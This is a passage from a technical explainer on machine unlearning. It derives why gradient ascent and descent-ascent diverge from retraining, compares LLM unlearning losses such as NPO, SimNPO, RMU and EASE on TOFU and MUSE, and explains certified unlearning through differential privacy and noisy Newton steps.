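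Training on all the data minimises the average loss plus the penalty. If a share s_all of the examples use a given coordinate, its weight w contributes s_all e^(−w) + (r/2)w² to this objective. Setting the derivative to zero gives w e^w = s_all/r, so w = W(s_all/r), where W is the Lambert function, defined by W(z)e^(W(z)) = z.

Retraining uses the average loss on the retain set instead. Descent-ascent uses the average loss on the retain set minus the average loss on the forget set. The three weights are

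w_original = W(s_all / r)

w_retrained = W(s_retain / r)

w_descent-ascent = W((s_retain − s_forget) / r)

where s_retain and s_forget are the shares of the retain set and the forget set that use the coordinate.

Suppose someone removes 100 of 1,000 examples at random, and the ridge strength r is 0.1. One coordinate appears in 200 of the examples, of which 180 are retained and 20 are in the forget set. Its share is therefore 0.2 in the full set (200/1,000), the retained set (180/900) and the forget set (20/100). The original and retrained weights are both W(2), or about 0.853, so an ideal unlearning method would leave this weight unchanged. Descent-ascent instead drives it to W(0), which is 0. The model then can't classify any of the 200 examples, including the 180 retained ones that it should still classify correctly.

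Descent-ascent fails here because it removes the forgotten examples twice. The average loss on the retain set already leaves them out, and the ascent term then subtracts their loss as well. Since both averages count equally in the objective, the 20 forgotten examples cancel the effect of the 180 retained ones, and only the ridge penalty remains, which pulls the weight to zero. Multiplying the ascent term by 0.1 would reduce the damage, giving a weight of 0.805, but any ascent makes the result worse in this example.

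The outcome changes when the forget set isn't a perfectly representative sample. The table applies the formulas to four coordinates, keeping the totals at 900 retained and 100 forgotten examples.

| Examples using the coordinate | Original weight | Retrained weight | Where descent-ascent leads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 retained, 20 forgotten | 0.853 | 0.853 | 0 |
| 190 retained, 10 forgotten | 0.853 | 0.878 | 0.606 |
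| 150 retained, 50 forgotten | 0.853 | 0.771 | falls without limit |
| 0 retained, 20 forgotten | 0.169 | 0 | falls without limit |

With 190 retained and 10 forgotten examples on the coordinate, it is more common in the retain set than in the full data, so retraining would raise its weight. Descent-ascent lowers the weight from the first step, so stopping early can only limit the error. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues prove that, for any dataset of this kind, the retrained weight and the descent-ascent weight lie on opposite sides of the original whenever the ratio of forgotten to retained examples on the coordinate falls within a certain range, which is about 0.010 to 0.111 for the totals used here.

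With 150 retained and 50 forgotten examples, descent-ascent first moves this weight toward its retrained value of 0.771, then passes it and keeps going. An operator could get this weight right by stopping as it reached 0.771. But all the weights change during the same run, and they may not reach their retrained values at the same time.

These formulas describe a method that takes both kinds of step at once. The paper shows that alternating between them gives nearly the same result when the learning rate is small, except that the effective strength of the ridge penalty changes.

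A natural remedy would be to train on the retain set afterwards. In logistic regression this works, because the retraining objective has only one minimum. For models with several minima, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues construct a counterexample using a two-weight classifier and 14 training points at four positions:

- five negative points at −1
- four positive points at 1
- one negative point at 3
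- four positive points at 4

The best solution on all the data misclassifies only the point at 3. Suppose someone asks to remove two of the four points at 4. Retraining keeps essentially the same solution, which gets 11 of the 12 remaining points right. In descent-ascent, the two forgotten points cancel the two retained points at the same position, so the method favors a different solution that gets the point at 3 right and both remaining points at 4 wrong. That solution is a local minimum, and ordinary training on the retain set may not get the model out of it. Changing the relative size of the ascent steps would fix this case, but the researchers note that a similar counterexample exists for any fixed ratio.

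### Tests on an image classifier

To find out whether real networks fail in the same way, Mavrothalassitis and colleagues ran ascent and descent-ascent on ResNet-9, a small image classifier, trained on the 50,000 photographs of CIFAR-10. They measured the results with KLoM, short for KL divergence of margins, which Georgiev, Rinberg and colleagues introduced in *Attribute-to-Delete* (2024). KLoM compares many unlearned models with many retrained ones:

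1. Train 100 models without the forget set, and apply the unlearning method to 100 models trained on all the data.
2. For a given image, compute every model's margin, which here measures how strongly the model favours the correct class over the others.
3. Limit the margins to between −100 and 100, and sort each group of 100 into 20 bins. This gives one histogram P for the retrained models and another, Q, for the unlearned models.
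4. Compute the KL divergence from the two histograms, which is the sum of P log(P/Q) over the bins.

The score is zero when the histograms match, and in practice it is at most about 12. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues summarised each set of images by its 95th percentile, the score that only 5% of the images exceed. Successful unlearning requires a low score on both the forget set and a validation set of images that no model trained on. The original model scores low on the validation set but high on the forget set. The comparison needs many models, because with only 20 or 50 in each group, original and retrained models appeared to differ substantially even on images where they should agree.

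The researchers used nine forget sets of 10, 100 or 500 images. Three were random, and six contained images that stood out in an influence matrix, which estimates how much each training image affects the model's predictions on every other. They built these six from the matrix's first and second principal components, its two strongest patterns of shared influence. They tried 35 combinations of learning rate and number of epochs for plain ascent, and 48 combinations of settings for descent-ascent.

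Most runs either barely changed the model or broke it. For one set of highly influential images, no setting showed any sign of unlearning. On random images, some runs of plain ascent improved the forget-set score but seriously damaged the model. The best results the paper describes for descent-ascent came from a set based on the second principal component. On that set, some runs improved the forget-set score without breaking the model, but they used about 25% of the computation of full retraining to remove 100 images, or 0.2% of the data.

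Plain ascent seemed to work in some runs that removed only 10 random images. Mavrothalassitis and colleagues call this an illusion, because those runs needed a particular learning rate and stopping time, which the researchers could identify only from the final scores. Computing those scores requires retrained models, and an operator who had a retrained model could use it instead of running ascent.

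The choice of dataset can also make a method look better than it is. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, contains many near-duplicates. When the researchers removed 10% of it, the original models scored 1.79 on the forget set, hardly above their 1.65 on the retain set, so a method that did nothing would pass this test. The researchers recommend measuring the gap between original and retrained models before testing any unlearning method.

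### Whether correlation explains the difference

Mavrothalassitis and colleagues attribute the failures to statistical dependence between the forget set and the retain set. This would also explain the favourable result of Melamed and colleagues, who assume almost no overlap between examples. The logistic regression formulas support this explanation. In the last row of the table, the forgotten examples use a coordinate that no retained example uses. Retraining would reduce that coordinate's weight from 0.169 to 0. Descent-ascent also reduces it, so a step of the right size would reach 0 exactly. Melamed and colleagues' theorem describes the same situation with a different penalty and loss.

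The size of the step also matters. Suppose 200 identical examples determine one weight of a max-margin linear classifier. The weight is 1, and if the examples contribute equally, each has a multiplier of 0.005. Subtracting 20 of them with Melamed and colleagues' rule gives a weight of 0.9, while retraining on the other 180 would leave it at 1. Their theorem doesn't cover such data, and the step goes in the wrong direction because the examples overlap, but the error is only 10%. Running descent-ascent until it converges would reduce the weight to zero, so much of the damage comes from running the method that long.

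Wu and colleagues provide a more general way to compare ascent with retraining. If removing a share ρ of the data moves the best weights only slightly, they show that the change is approximately

w_retrained − w_original ≈ (ρ / (1 − ρ)) H⁻¹ ∇L_F

where ∇L_F is the gradient of the average loss on the forget set and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retain set. Plain ascent uses the same gradient without H⁻¹. Multiplying by H⁻¹ reduces the change in directions where the retained loss curves steeply, which are the directions that the retained examples strongly constrain. When the forgotten examples have nothing in common with the retained ones, the only curvature in the relevant directions may come from a ridge penalty. That curvature is the same in every direction, so ascent points the right way. When the two sets overlap, ascent moves too far in the directions they share.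 The formula assumes that the original model sits exactly at a minimum and that the retrained one is nearby, which a deep network needn't satisfy.

Chang and Khanna (2026), in *Why Some Models Resist Unlearning*, also conclude that the outcome depends on how the retained and forgotten sets are related. They measure alignment, the extent to which the losses on different examples curve in the same directions around the trained weights. When retained and forgotten examples are closely aligned, the descent and ascent steps mostly cancel and the model stays where it was. They prove that, in a small convolutional network, noisy data, which the model has to memorise, produce weaker alignment and are easier to unlearn. This agrees with Melamed and colleagues' result for nearly orthogonal inputs. However, Chang and Khanna count unlearning as successful when the weights leave the neighbourhood of the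 original solution, which can happen without the model getting any closer to the retrained one.

Strong dependence between the forget and retain sets doesn't always move gradient ascent away from the retrained model. Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich (2026) show this in *Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?*, using constructed data with two signals. One is a shortcut that predicts the label in both sets. The other predicts the label in the retain set and the opposite label in the forget set, so it cancels out in the full data, and the original model relies entirely on the shortcut. Retraining without the forget set, however small that set is, produces a model that relies mainly on the second signal. Gradient ascent eventually reaches the retrained model's balance between the two signals, but it can take nearly as long as retraining. A single short step can't work here because the model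 has to learn the second signal, which the original never learned.

In the CIFAR-10 experiments, ascent was less likely to succeed on larger forget sets and on sets containing highly influential images. This is consistent with the correlation explanation but doesn't isolate correlation as the cause, because Mavrothalassitis and colleagues didn't directly measure how strongly each forget set was related to its retain set. They suggest estimating how much the examples in each set influence predictions on the other, then checking whether descent-ascent gets worse as that influence grows.

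## Changing the objective to keep the model usable

When plain ascent damages a model, the usual first repair is to add some training on data that should stay. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write the general objective as

minimise L_forget + λ L_retain

where λ is zero or positive and sets the weight of the second term. With λ = 0, plain ascent is the case

L_forget = average of log π(y | x) over the forget set

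Here x is a prompt, y is the answer in the training data, and π(y | x) is the probability the current model gives to the whole answer, which is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Lowering this average raises the model's loss on the forget set.

### Retain losses and drift penalties

There are two common choices for the second term. A retain loss is the ordinary training loss on the retain set:

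L_retain = − average of log π(y | x) over the retain set

Adding it to the ascent term gives descent-ascent, which papers on language models often call gradient difference, or GradDiff. The alternative is a drift penalty, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from the original model's on the same text:

L_drift = average over the retain set of Σᵢ KL( π(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) ‖ π_ref(· | x, y₍<ᵢ₎) )

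The original model is π_ref, y₍<ᵢ₎ is the answer's tokens before position i, and KL is the divergence that KLoM also uses. A retain loss keeps training the model on the retain text, whereas a drift penalty starts at zero and affects training only once the model's outputs differ from the original ones. The drift penalty also requires a second copy of the model, or its stored outputs, and it uses the original outputs on retained text as the target even where the forget set influenced them.

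Neither term is certain to improve on well-tuned plain ascent. When Yao, Chien and colleagues removed 2,000 code files from Yi-6B, plain ascent lowered the average score on four general tests from 45.5% to 45.4%. The average was 44.7% with descent on general pretraining text and 45.0% with a drift penalty on that text. With descent on other code files, accuracy on the forgotten files was 76.9%, closer than plain ascent's 78.2% to the target of 72.9%, the accuracy on new code. But the share of problems the model solved on HumanEval, a programming test, fell from 16.5% to 2.4%. The researchers still recommend descent on similar data because it made the result less sensitive to the choice of settings.

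The larger weakness is that the combined objective still has no minimum, so a long enough run makes the model unusable. This problem is separate from the failures that Mavrothalassitis and colleagues found when the forget and retain sets depend on each other.

Some methods try to stop one gradient from overpowering the other. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, describe one by Bu and colleagues that divides each loss gradient by its own length before combining them:

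g = g_retain / ‖g_retain‖ − g_forget / ‖g_forget‖

A small step against g lowers the retain loss and raises the forget loss. If the gradients of the two losses point in exactly the same direction, g is zero and the model does not move. The growing ascent gradient can no longer dominate the update, though the operator still has to decide when to stop.

### Deriving NPO from preference training

Negative preference optimization (NPO) replaces the ascent term with a loss that has a lower limit. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, derived it from direct preference optimization (DPO), a common form of alignment fine-tuning. Each DPO training example has a prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The loss is

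L_DPO = −(1/β) · average of log σ( β log [π(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)] )

where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) and β is a positive constant. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the original model, and when the rejected answer becomes less likely.

A forget set contains answers to reject but none to prefer. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat each forget-set answer as y_l and drop the term with y_w, which makes NPO a kind of preference training with only negative examples. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its original probability:

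r = π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)

The expression inside σ is now −β log r. Since σ(−t) = 1/(1 + e^t) and e^(β log r) = r^β, the loss becomes

L_NPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ(−β log r) = (2/β) · average of log(1 + r^β)

This is always positive and approaches zero as r does. The factor in front is 2/β instead of 1/β, which makes the loss match gradient ascent exactly when β is very small. In that case r^β is approximately 1 + β log r, so log(1 + r^β) is approximately log 2 + (β/2) log r. Substituting this gives

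L_NPO ≈ (2/β) log 2 + average of log π(y | x) − average of log π_ref(y | x)

Only the middle term, the ascent objective, depends on the current weights, so the gradient of NPO approaches that of gradient ascent as β goes to 0.

### How the push fades

For any β, the gradient of the NPO loss on one example is

[2r^β / (1 + r^β)] · ∇ log π(y | x)

Gradient ascent has the same expression with 1 in place of the bracket. The bracket is therefore a weight that shrinks as the answer becomes less likely:

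| r | Weight at β = 0.1 | Weight at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| 0.000001 | 0.40 | 0.000002 |

At the start r is 1, so NPO's first step is the same as a step of ascent and also pushes only weakly on confidently memorised tokens. Later, NPO slows down where ascent would keep pushing at full strength.

Because r compares probabilities of whole answers, the weight depends heavily on answer length. If the probability of every token halves and β is 0.1, the weight is 0.67 for an answer of 10 tokens but 0.06 for one of 50. On the 4,096-token code sequences in the Yi-6B experiment, the weight would drop to 0.02 after the average loss per token had risen by only about 0.011, while the estimated target was a rise of 0.35. Applying NPO to long documents would therefore require a much smaller β or a correction for length. Adam's rescaling would partly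 offset the shrinking weight if the forget set were the only source of gradients, but with a retain loss in the objective, the retain gradient would dominate the update.

Zhang and colleagues prove that in logistic regression, the weights' distance from the original model after t steps is proportional to t under ascent, but only to roughly log t under NPO. The proof assumes that the forget examples are nearly orthogonal and that there are no more of them than input dimensions. The result does not show that NPO brings the model close to the retrained one, because it concerns only distance from the original.

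They also tested NPO on TOFU with Llama-2-7B, running ten epochs at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. They measured forget quality, the p-value of a test that compares the unlearned and retrained models' answers on the forget set, and counted anything above 0.05 as meaningful forgetting. When they removed 1% of TOFU's authors, ascent reached its best forget quality at the sixth update and then fell sharply, with or without a retain loss. When they removed 5%, only versions of NPO passed 0.05. At 10%, only NPO with a retain loss did so while keeping the model useful. That model's answers about forgotten authors were fluent but wrong, whereas models unlearned by ascent often produced gibberish.

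The comparison plots each method at the epoch where its forget quality peaked, and finding that epoch requires a retrained model. NPO depends less on the choice of epoch because its forget quality levelled off instead of collapsing, but it does depend on the weight of the retain loss. In the 10% task, raising that weight from 0 to 2 improved both forget quality and usefulness, perhaps because it preserved the usual form of an answer while NPO removed the facts. Raising it to 5 reduced forget quality. Removing 50% of the authors took a retain weight of 5, and removing 90% took a weight of 12.

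### SimNPO, AltPO and RMU

NPO lowers every answer relative to the original model, even one that the original model hardly knew. Fan and colleagues call this reference model bias, and argue that it spends effort on weakly memorised answers at the expense of strongly memorised ones. Their alternative, SimNPO, drops the original model from the loss and divides by the number of tokens |y|:

L_SimNPO = −(2/β) · average of log σ( −(β/|y|) log π(y | x) − γ )

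The margin γ is often set to zero. The gradient then has the same fading weight as NPO, except that the geometric mean of the answer's token probabilities replaces r, and the whole gradient is divided by |y|. With β = 2.5, the fading weight starts at 0.99 for an answer with a mean token probability of 0.99, and at 0.09 for one with a mean of 0.3. SimNPO therefore concentrates on memorised answers from the first step and does not need a second model in memory.

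The loss also has no term that keeps the model near its starting point. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports that models trained with SimNPO often drift far from the original and lose much of their usefulness, even with a retain loss.

AltPO restores the preferred answer that NPO leaves out. In *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) observe that NPO often produces nonsense because it doesn't guide the model on what to answer instead. They generate several plausible alternative answers to each forget-set question, then train with DPO and a retain loss, using the alternatives as the preferred answers and the original as the rejected one. They use several alternatives because training on one would make the model confidently repeat a single false answer. The operator has to generate these answers and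 accept that the model is learning invented facts.

Li and colleagues introduced representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) with WMDP. RMU changes the model's activations, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Training moves the activations for hazardous text close to a fixed random vector and keeps those for ordinary text nearly the same as before. RMU doesn't require a correct answer to suppress, so it suits a collection of papers on a dangerous subject. Ren and colleagues class it as suppression, and nothing would lead a retrained model to produce random activations on hazardous text.

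### Benchmark results for the different losses

*What Should Remain After Forgetting?* (Cong, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares its own method with all of these losses except AltPO. The table gives the paper's results on MUSE's news articles, scored from 0 to 100. Scores closer to the retrained model's are better.

| Model | Reproducing the forgotten articles | Answering questions about them | Performance on retained material |
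|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.9 | 64.4 | 55.5 |
| Retrained | 20.2 | 31.7 | 56.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Descent-ascent | 32.5 | 34.8 | 46.0 |
| NPO | 29.1 | 32.9 | 46.5 |
| SimNPO | 46.1 | 60.4 | 50.1 |
| RMU | 38.6 | 50.9 | 49.6 |

Plain gradient ascent left the model unusable. NPO came closest to the retrained model on the articles to be forgotten but lost nine points on the retained material. SimNPO preserved more of that performance but unlearned very little.

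On TOFU, whether SimNPO or NPO scored higher depended on the model. For removing 10% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, Cong and colleagues report a forget quality of 0.45 for SimNPO and 0.09 for NPO. On the newer Llama-3.1-8B, SimNPO scored 0.26 and NPO 0.56. Ascent scored almost zero on both models. On a model with one billion weights, NPO took 73 seconds per epoch and descent-ascent took 39, probably because NPO also has to compute the original model's probabilities.

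*OpenUnlearning* gave each method 27 tuning trials on TOFU and combined scores for forgetting, privacy and usefulness into one number between 0 and 1. The retrained model scored 0.58, SimNPO 0.53 and RMU 0.52, though the RMU model lost much of its usefulness. SimNPO kept the model fully useful, contrary to the report in *Unlearning That Lasts*. NPO and AltPO both scored 0.15, and descent-ascent scored 0.009. Descent-ascent did badly because it forgot too much. Its forgetting score was 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the retrained model, so tests for membership in the training data easily detected the difference.

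Tuning probably explains part of the disagreement. *OpenUnlearning* chose settings by forgetting and usefulness alone, because an operator would have no retrained model to measure privacy against. This favors settings that make the model forget more than retraining would. The paper also found that combining the scores differently produced a very different ranking. The evidence supports replacing plain ascent, but it does not show which loss would work best on an untested model.

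### The missing-targets problem

None of these loss functions specifies what the loss on each forgotten example should be after unlearning. Georgiev and colleagues call this the missing-targets problem in *Attribute-to-Delete*. The loss on some forgotten examples should not rise at all, because a model retrained without the forget set would still predict them well. In a web article about the work, Georgiev, Park and colleagues give the example of a Harry Potter sentence about a man making telephone calls and shouting, which resembles text found elsewhere. The loss on some retained examples should rise, if similar examples in the forget set had helped the model predict them.

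Forgotten examples whose losses should rise reach the retrained model's level at different times. Georgiev and colleagues tracked individual images through a run of SCRUB, a method that moves a classifier's outputs away from the original ones on the forget set while holding them steady on the retain set. Many forgotten images passed their targets and then moved further away as the run continued, so no single stopping time suited all of them. NPO's fading weight does not solve this, because the point where it fades depends on β and the length of the answer, neither of which is related to what retraining would produce.

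A small regression experiment in *Attribute-to-Delete* shows that the forget set is useful for unlearning, provided that its examples come with the right targets. The researchers fitted a linear model with 400 weights to 100 random points, using a ridge penalty, and then removed five points. Descent-ascent, which has no target for the removed points, moved quickly towards the retrained solution at first, then went past it and diverged. Training on the retrained model's predictions for all 100 points converged to the right solution. Training on its predictions for the retained points alone made almost no progress, because less than 0.01% of the necessary change lay in directions that those points could affect.

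### Predicting the retrained model's outputs

Georgiev and colleagues first tested the case where the targets were known. They took the outputs of real retrained image classifiers and trained the original classifier to reproduce them on the forget set and a sample of the retain set. This used less than 5% of the computation of full retraining, while partial retraining needed more than 60% to do as well on the forget set. Stopping too late was also no longer a serious problem, because an example that had reached its target generally stayed there.

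In practice those outputs are unavailable, so the full method, datamodel matching, predicts them:

1. Train many models on random halves of the training data.
2. For each image x and each class, fit a linear formula that predicts the model's output from the list of training examples it saw. The coefficient cᵢ(x) estimates how much including example i changes the output.
3. To remove a forget set F, subtract its examples' estimated effects from the original output f(x), which gives the target h(x) = f(x) − Σ cᵢ(x), summed over the examples in F.
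4. Fine-tune the original model on the forget set and a sample of the retain set to minimise the squared difference between its outputs and h(x).

The coefficients cover each training image's effect on itself and on every other training image. Leaving out the effects between images made little difference for random forget sets but made the predictions much worse for sets of related images.

On CIFAR-10 and a subset of ImageNet, datamodel matching came close to full retraining on KLoM and did not reduce accuracy on retained or new images. The earlier gradient methods often scored worse than the unmodified model, even though the researchers tuned them separately for each forget set. Datamodel matching's main remaining error was on some retained images, possibly because fine-tuning removed part of the original model's overfitting to them.

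The figure of 5% leaves out the first two steps of the procedure, which the researchers treat as a one-time computation. They trained 20,000 models for their main results and found that 1,000 were enough for effective unlearning. If training a model on half the data takes half the computation, training 1,000 of them takes as much as 500 full trainings, and the method uses less total computation than retraining only after about 526 removal requests. TRAK, a faster way to estimate the coefficients, used a thousandth of the computation of the main version, which would lower that number to about 11. Its results were worse than with the full estimates but better than those of earlier methods. Both request counts assume that the coefficients stay accurate as removals change the model, which the researchers did not test.

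The method is harder to apply to language models, because it needs coefficients for each possible output, and there are tens of thousands of possible tokens at every position. Training a model to match the right outputs may also leave traces of the forgotten material in its weights. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) found that a model trained to match a retrained model's outputs relearned the forgotten material faster than the retrained model did.

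### Predictive posterior correction

Cong and colleagues also aim at the retrained model's outputs, but they correct the original model's predictions as it generates text. Their method is called EASE. For a prompt q and an answer y, they define the forget set's contribution as

Δ(y, q) = log p_original(y | q) − log p_retrained(y | q)

Subtracting Δ from the original log-probabilities would give exactly the retrained model's predictions. Since Δ is unknown, EASE estimates it with two small assistant models, made from the first layers of the original model and a few additional trainable weights.

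The operator first finds the retained examples whose questions are most similar to those in the forget set. The deletion assistant learns the forget set and these neighbours. The compensation assistant learns only the neighbours. Each assistant's loss is the ordinary training loss on its own examples plus a penalty that pushes its predictions towards uniform on the remaining data. At every token, EASE then computes

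corrected logits = original logits − b₁ · deletion logits + b₂ · compensation logits

where b₁ and b₂ are positive constants. Subtracting the deletion assistant's logits removes support for the forgotten answers and their neighbours, and adding the compensation assistant's logits restores the neighbours.

The paper also proves a limit on how closely methods that only make an answer unlikely can match retraining. If the retrained model would give some set of answers a total probability of 0.30 and the unlearned model gives it 0.01, the two models differ by at least 0.29 in total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities they give to any set of answers. This limit applies to ascent, NPO and refusal training whenever the retained data support an answer that the method suppresses.

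A second result bounds the error of EASE. If the estimate of Δ is within ε of the truth for every answer, apart from a constant that cancels out, each corrected probability is within a factor of e^(2ε) of the retrained model's. This factor is 1.22 when ε is 0.1 and 7.4 when ε is 1. The paper does not prove that the assistants achieve any particular ε.

On TOFU, EASE had the best aggregate score in five of six tests. When removing 1, 5 and 10% of the authors from Llama-2-7B, it scored 0.67, 0.64 and 0.63, compared with 0.64, 0.64 and 0.63 for the retrained models. EASE could score higher than a retrained model because the score is the harmonic mean of forgetting and usefulness, and does not measure distance from retraining.

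Another test did measure that distance, using the truth ratio, which compares the probabilities a model gives to false and true versions of an answer. After 5% of the authors were removed, the KL divergence between the retrained and unlearned models' truth ratios was 0.016 for EASE, 0.050 for ULD (an earlier method that also subtracts logits) and 0.268 for SimNPO. The confidence intervals for EASE and ULD overlap.

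Cong and colleagues also wrote 232 prompts, each about one forgotten and one retained author. They report that EASE leaked 22.2% less than ULD, measured by word overlap with the forgotten answer. The overlap was 0.245 for EASE, 0.315 for ULD and 0.282 for the retrained model, so EASE fell below the retrained model by slightly more than ULD exceeded it. On MUSE's news articles, EASE again scored below the retrained model on reproducing the text, at 13.1 against 20.2, but nearly matched it on questions about the articles, at 32.3 against 31.7. EASE scored 49.9 on retained material.

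EASE needed 400 retained examples on TOFU, where most of the other methods used 3,600, and each training epoch took about as long as one of descent-ascent. Picking the neighbours at random reduced TOFU's measure of usefulness from 0.63 to 0.15 in the 5% test. The operator also has to run both assistants alongside the original model for every token generated. The original model still contains whatever it learned from the forget set, and the deletion assistant has been trained on that set again.

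## Obtaining a provable bound on what remains

Certified unlearning is approximate unlearning with a proven limit, stated in terms of differential privacy, on how much a network still reveals about the removed data. The methods described so far do not give an operator such a limit. Melamed and colleagues' theorem assumes that the training examples are almost unrelated to each other, and EASE's error bound depends on its assistant models reaching an accuracy that nobody has proved they reach.

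### The definition and how to read it

The definition compares two procedures. One trains a model on all the data and then unlearns the forget set. The other, called the reference procedure, never sees the forget set. The unlearning is (ε, δ)-certified if, for every dataset, every forget set and every set S of possible weights,

P(unlearned weights are in S) ≤ e^ε · P(reference weights are in S) + δ

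P(reference weights are in S) ≤ e^ε · P(unlearned weights are in S) + δ

S can be any outcome an observer might check for, such as the model completing a particular sentence correctly. If ε is 1 and δ is close to zero, an outcome with a 1% chance under the reference procedure has at most about a 2.7% chance after unlearning, because e¹ is about 2.72.

ε also limits what an observer can infer. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that a model came from unlearning or from the reference procedure. Examining the model can multiply those odds by at most e^ε. With ε = 1, the odds rise from 1:1 to at most 2.72:1, so the observer can be at most 73% confident that the data were used. An observer who started at 10% could reach at most 23%.

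| ε | Largest factor | A 1% outcome becomes at most | Confidence from even odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 3 | 20 | 20% | 95% |
| 30 | 10 trillion | no useful limit | no useful limit |

δ is an allowance for failure. A procedure that returned the original model once in 100,000 runs and a perfectly retrained one every other time would satisfy the definition with ε = 0 and δ = 0.00001.

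The probabilities are taken over the algorithm's own randomness, which comes from the initial weights, the order of the training batches and any noise the procedure adds. They are not taken over people or datasets, so a certificate does not mean that unlearning works for most requests. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* considers an observer who already knows the initial weights and the batch order, and for whom only the added noise is random.

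Retraining is the most natural reference procedure, but papers differ in their choice. *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah et al., 2025) mainly uses retraining followed by the same unlearning procedure with an empty forget set, so both sides of the comparison contain the same noise. This makes a bound easier to prove, but the reference model may then be a poor one. In the extreme case, a procedure that discarded the model and returned random weights would have a perfect certificate, with ε and δ both zero.

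### What the bound covers

A certificate on the weights also covers anything someone computes from them. An attacker who prompts the model, compresses it or fine-tunes it on other data would get nearly the same distribution of results from the reference model, and the same ε and δ bound the difference. *Certifying Concept Unlearning in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) instead bounds how often a removed concept leaks into a model's outputs, which is a weaker guarantee.

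The bound does not limit what the model learns from the retained data. If an operator removes one newspaper's report of a trial but keeps another's, the reference model is still trained on a report of the trial, so a certified model may describe the trial in full.

The definition also assumes that the observer sees only the unlearned model. Someone who kept a copy of the original can compare the two, and the difference may reveal the deleted data. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (Benarroch, Atif and Cappé, 2026) therefore assumes that the operator withdraws each earlier release. The guarantee also depends on the operator having actually run the algorithm, which a theorem cannot establish.

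### Why closeness is not enough

*Certified Data Removal from Machine Learning Models* (Guo, Goldstein and colleagues, 2019) uses a linear regression to show that an unlearned model can be very close to the retrained one and still reveal the removed data. Each training example has its own input coordinate, and the weight on that coordinate is nonzero if the example was in the training data and zero if it was not. A removal method that shrinks the weight from 0.5 to 0.001 comes very close to the retrained value of zero, but anyone who sees 0.001 knows that the example was in the training data.

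Noise hides the difference. If a procedure adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the weight in both cases, an observer can hardly distinguish a starting value of 0.001 from one of 0. More generally, suppose two weight vectors are at most a distance s apart. Adding independent Gaussian noise to every weight makes the results (ε, δ)-indistinguishable if the noise has standard deviation

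σ = (s/ε) √(2 ln(1.25/δ))

This formula applies for ε up to 1. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, σ is about 4.8s. A certificate built this way needs a proof that two results are at most s apart, and enough noise for that distance.

Gradient ascent provides neither. If the initial weights and batch order are fixed, ascent and retraining each produce a single weight vector, and the two vectors differ. If S contains only the vector from ascent, then ascent lands in S with probability 1 and retraining with probability 0, so the first inequality fails for every δ below 1. Random initial weights would spread out both sets of results, but a certificate would still need a proof that the two distributions overlap closely.

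An operator could get a certificate by running ascent, shrinking the weight vector to length C₀ if it is longer, and then adding noise. Any two vectors of length C₀ or less are at most 2C₀ apart, so noise of about 9.7C₀ per weight is enough for ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. But the proof also holds if the operator skips the ascent, so ascent contributes nothing to the guarantee. Koloskova and colleagues apply the same shrinking and noise to the original model as a baseline, which they call output perturbation.

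### The relation to differential privacy

Differential privacy applies the same two inequalities to training. Any two datasets that differ in a single example must produce nearly the same distribution of models. A model trained this way already meets the unlearning definition for any one example, so the operator can satisfy a request to remove one without changing the model.

This protection weakens as more examples are removed. If training is (ε, δ)-private for one example, the standard result for k examples is only (kε, k e^(kε) δ)-privacy. To keep a total ε of 1 when removing 500 examples, the developer would have to train with an ε of 0.002 per example, which requires a lot of noise.

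Certified unlearning requires less than differential privacy, because the procedure can look at the forget set and has to hide only what it removed. Guo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a nearest-neighbour classifier, which stores its training examples and gives a new input the label of the most similar one. This classifier is not differentially private, but deleting an example from storage removes it perfectly. They describe retraining and differential privacy as two ends of a range. Retraining adds no noise but takes a lot of computation for each deletion request, while private training takes no further computation but reduces accuracy from the start.

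### A Newton step for convex models

Guo and colleagues developed a certified method for linear classifiers whose loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward in every direction and has a single minimum. Their loss is a sum over n examples plus a ridge penalty (λn/2)‖w‖². To remove example x from the trained weights w*, they take one step of Newton's method:

w_new = w* + H⁻¹ (λw* + ∇ℓ(x; w*))

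As in Wu and colleagues' approximation to retraining, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss on the retained data, and H⁻¹ corrects the gradient that ascent would use. For least-squares regression, the loss is quadratic, so the step gives exactly the retrained solution, and ε is zero without any added noise.

For logistic regression the step leaves a small error, which Guo and colleagues measure by the gradient u of the retained loss at the new weights. At the retrained solution, u would be zero. If no input is longer than 1, the length of u is at most

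1 / (λ²(n − 1))

With 10,001 examples and λ = 0.01, this bound is 1.

To mask the error left by a removal, the developer draws a random vector b once, before training, and adds b·w to the training loss. A developer who trained without b cannot use this certificate later. After a removal, the new weights only approximately minimise the loss on the retained data with b, but they exactly minimise it with b − u, where u is the gradient of the loss with b at those weights. If b and b − u are almost equally likely draws, the new weights are almost as likely to result from retraining as from the removal. For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, each coordinate of b needs a standard deviation of about 4.4 times the largest permitted length of u.

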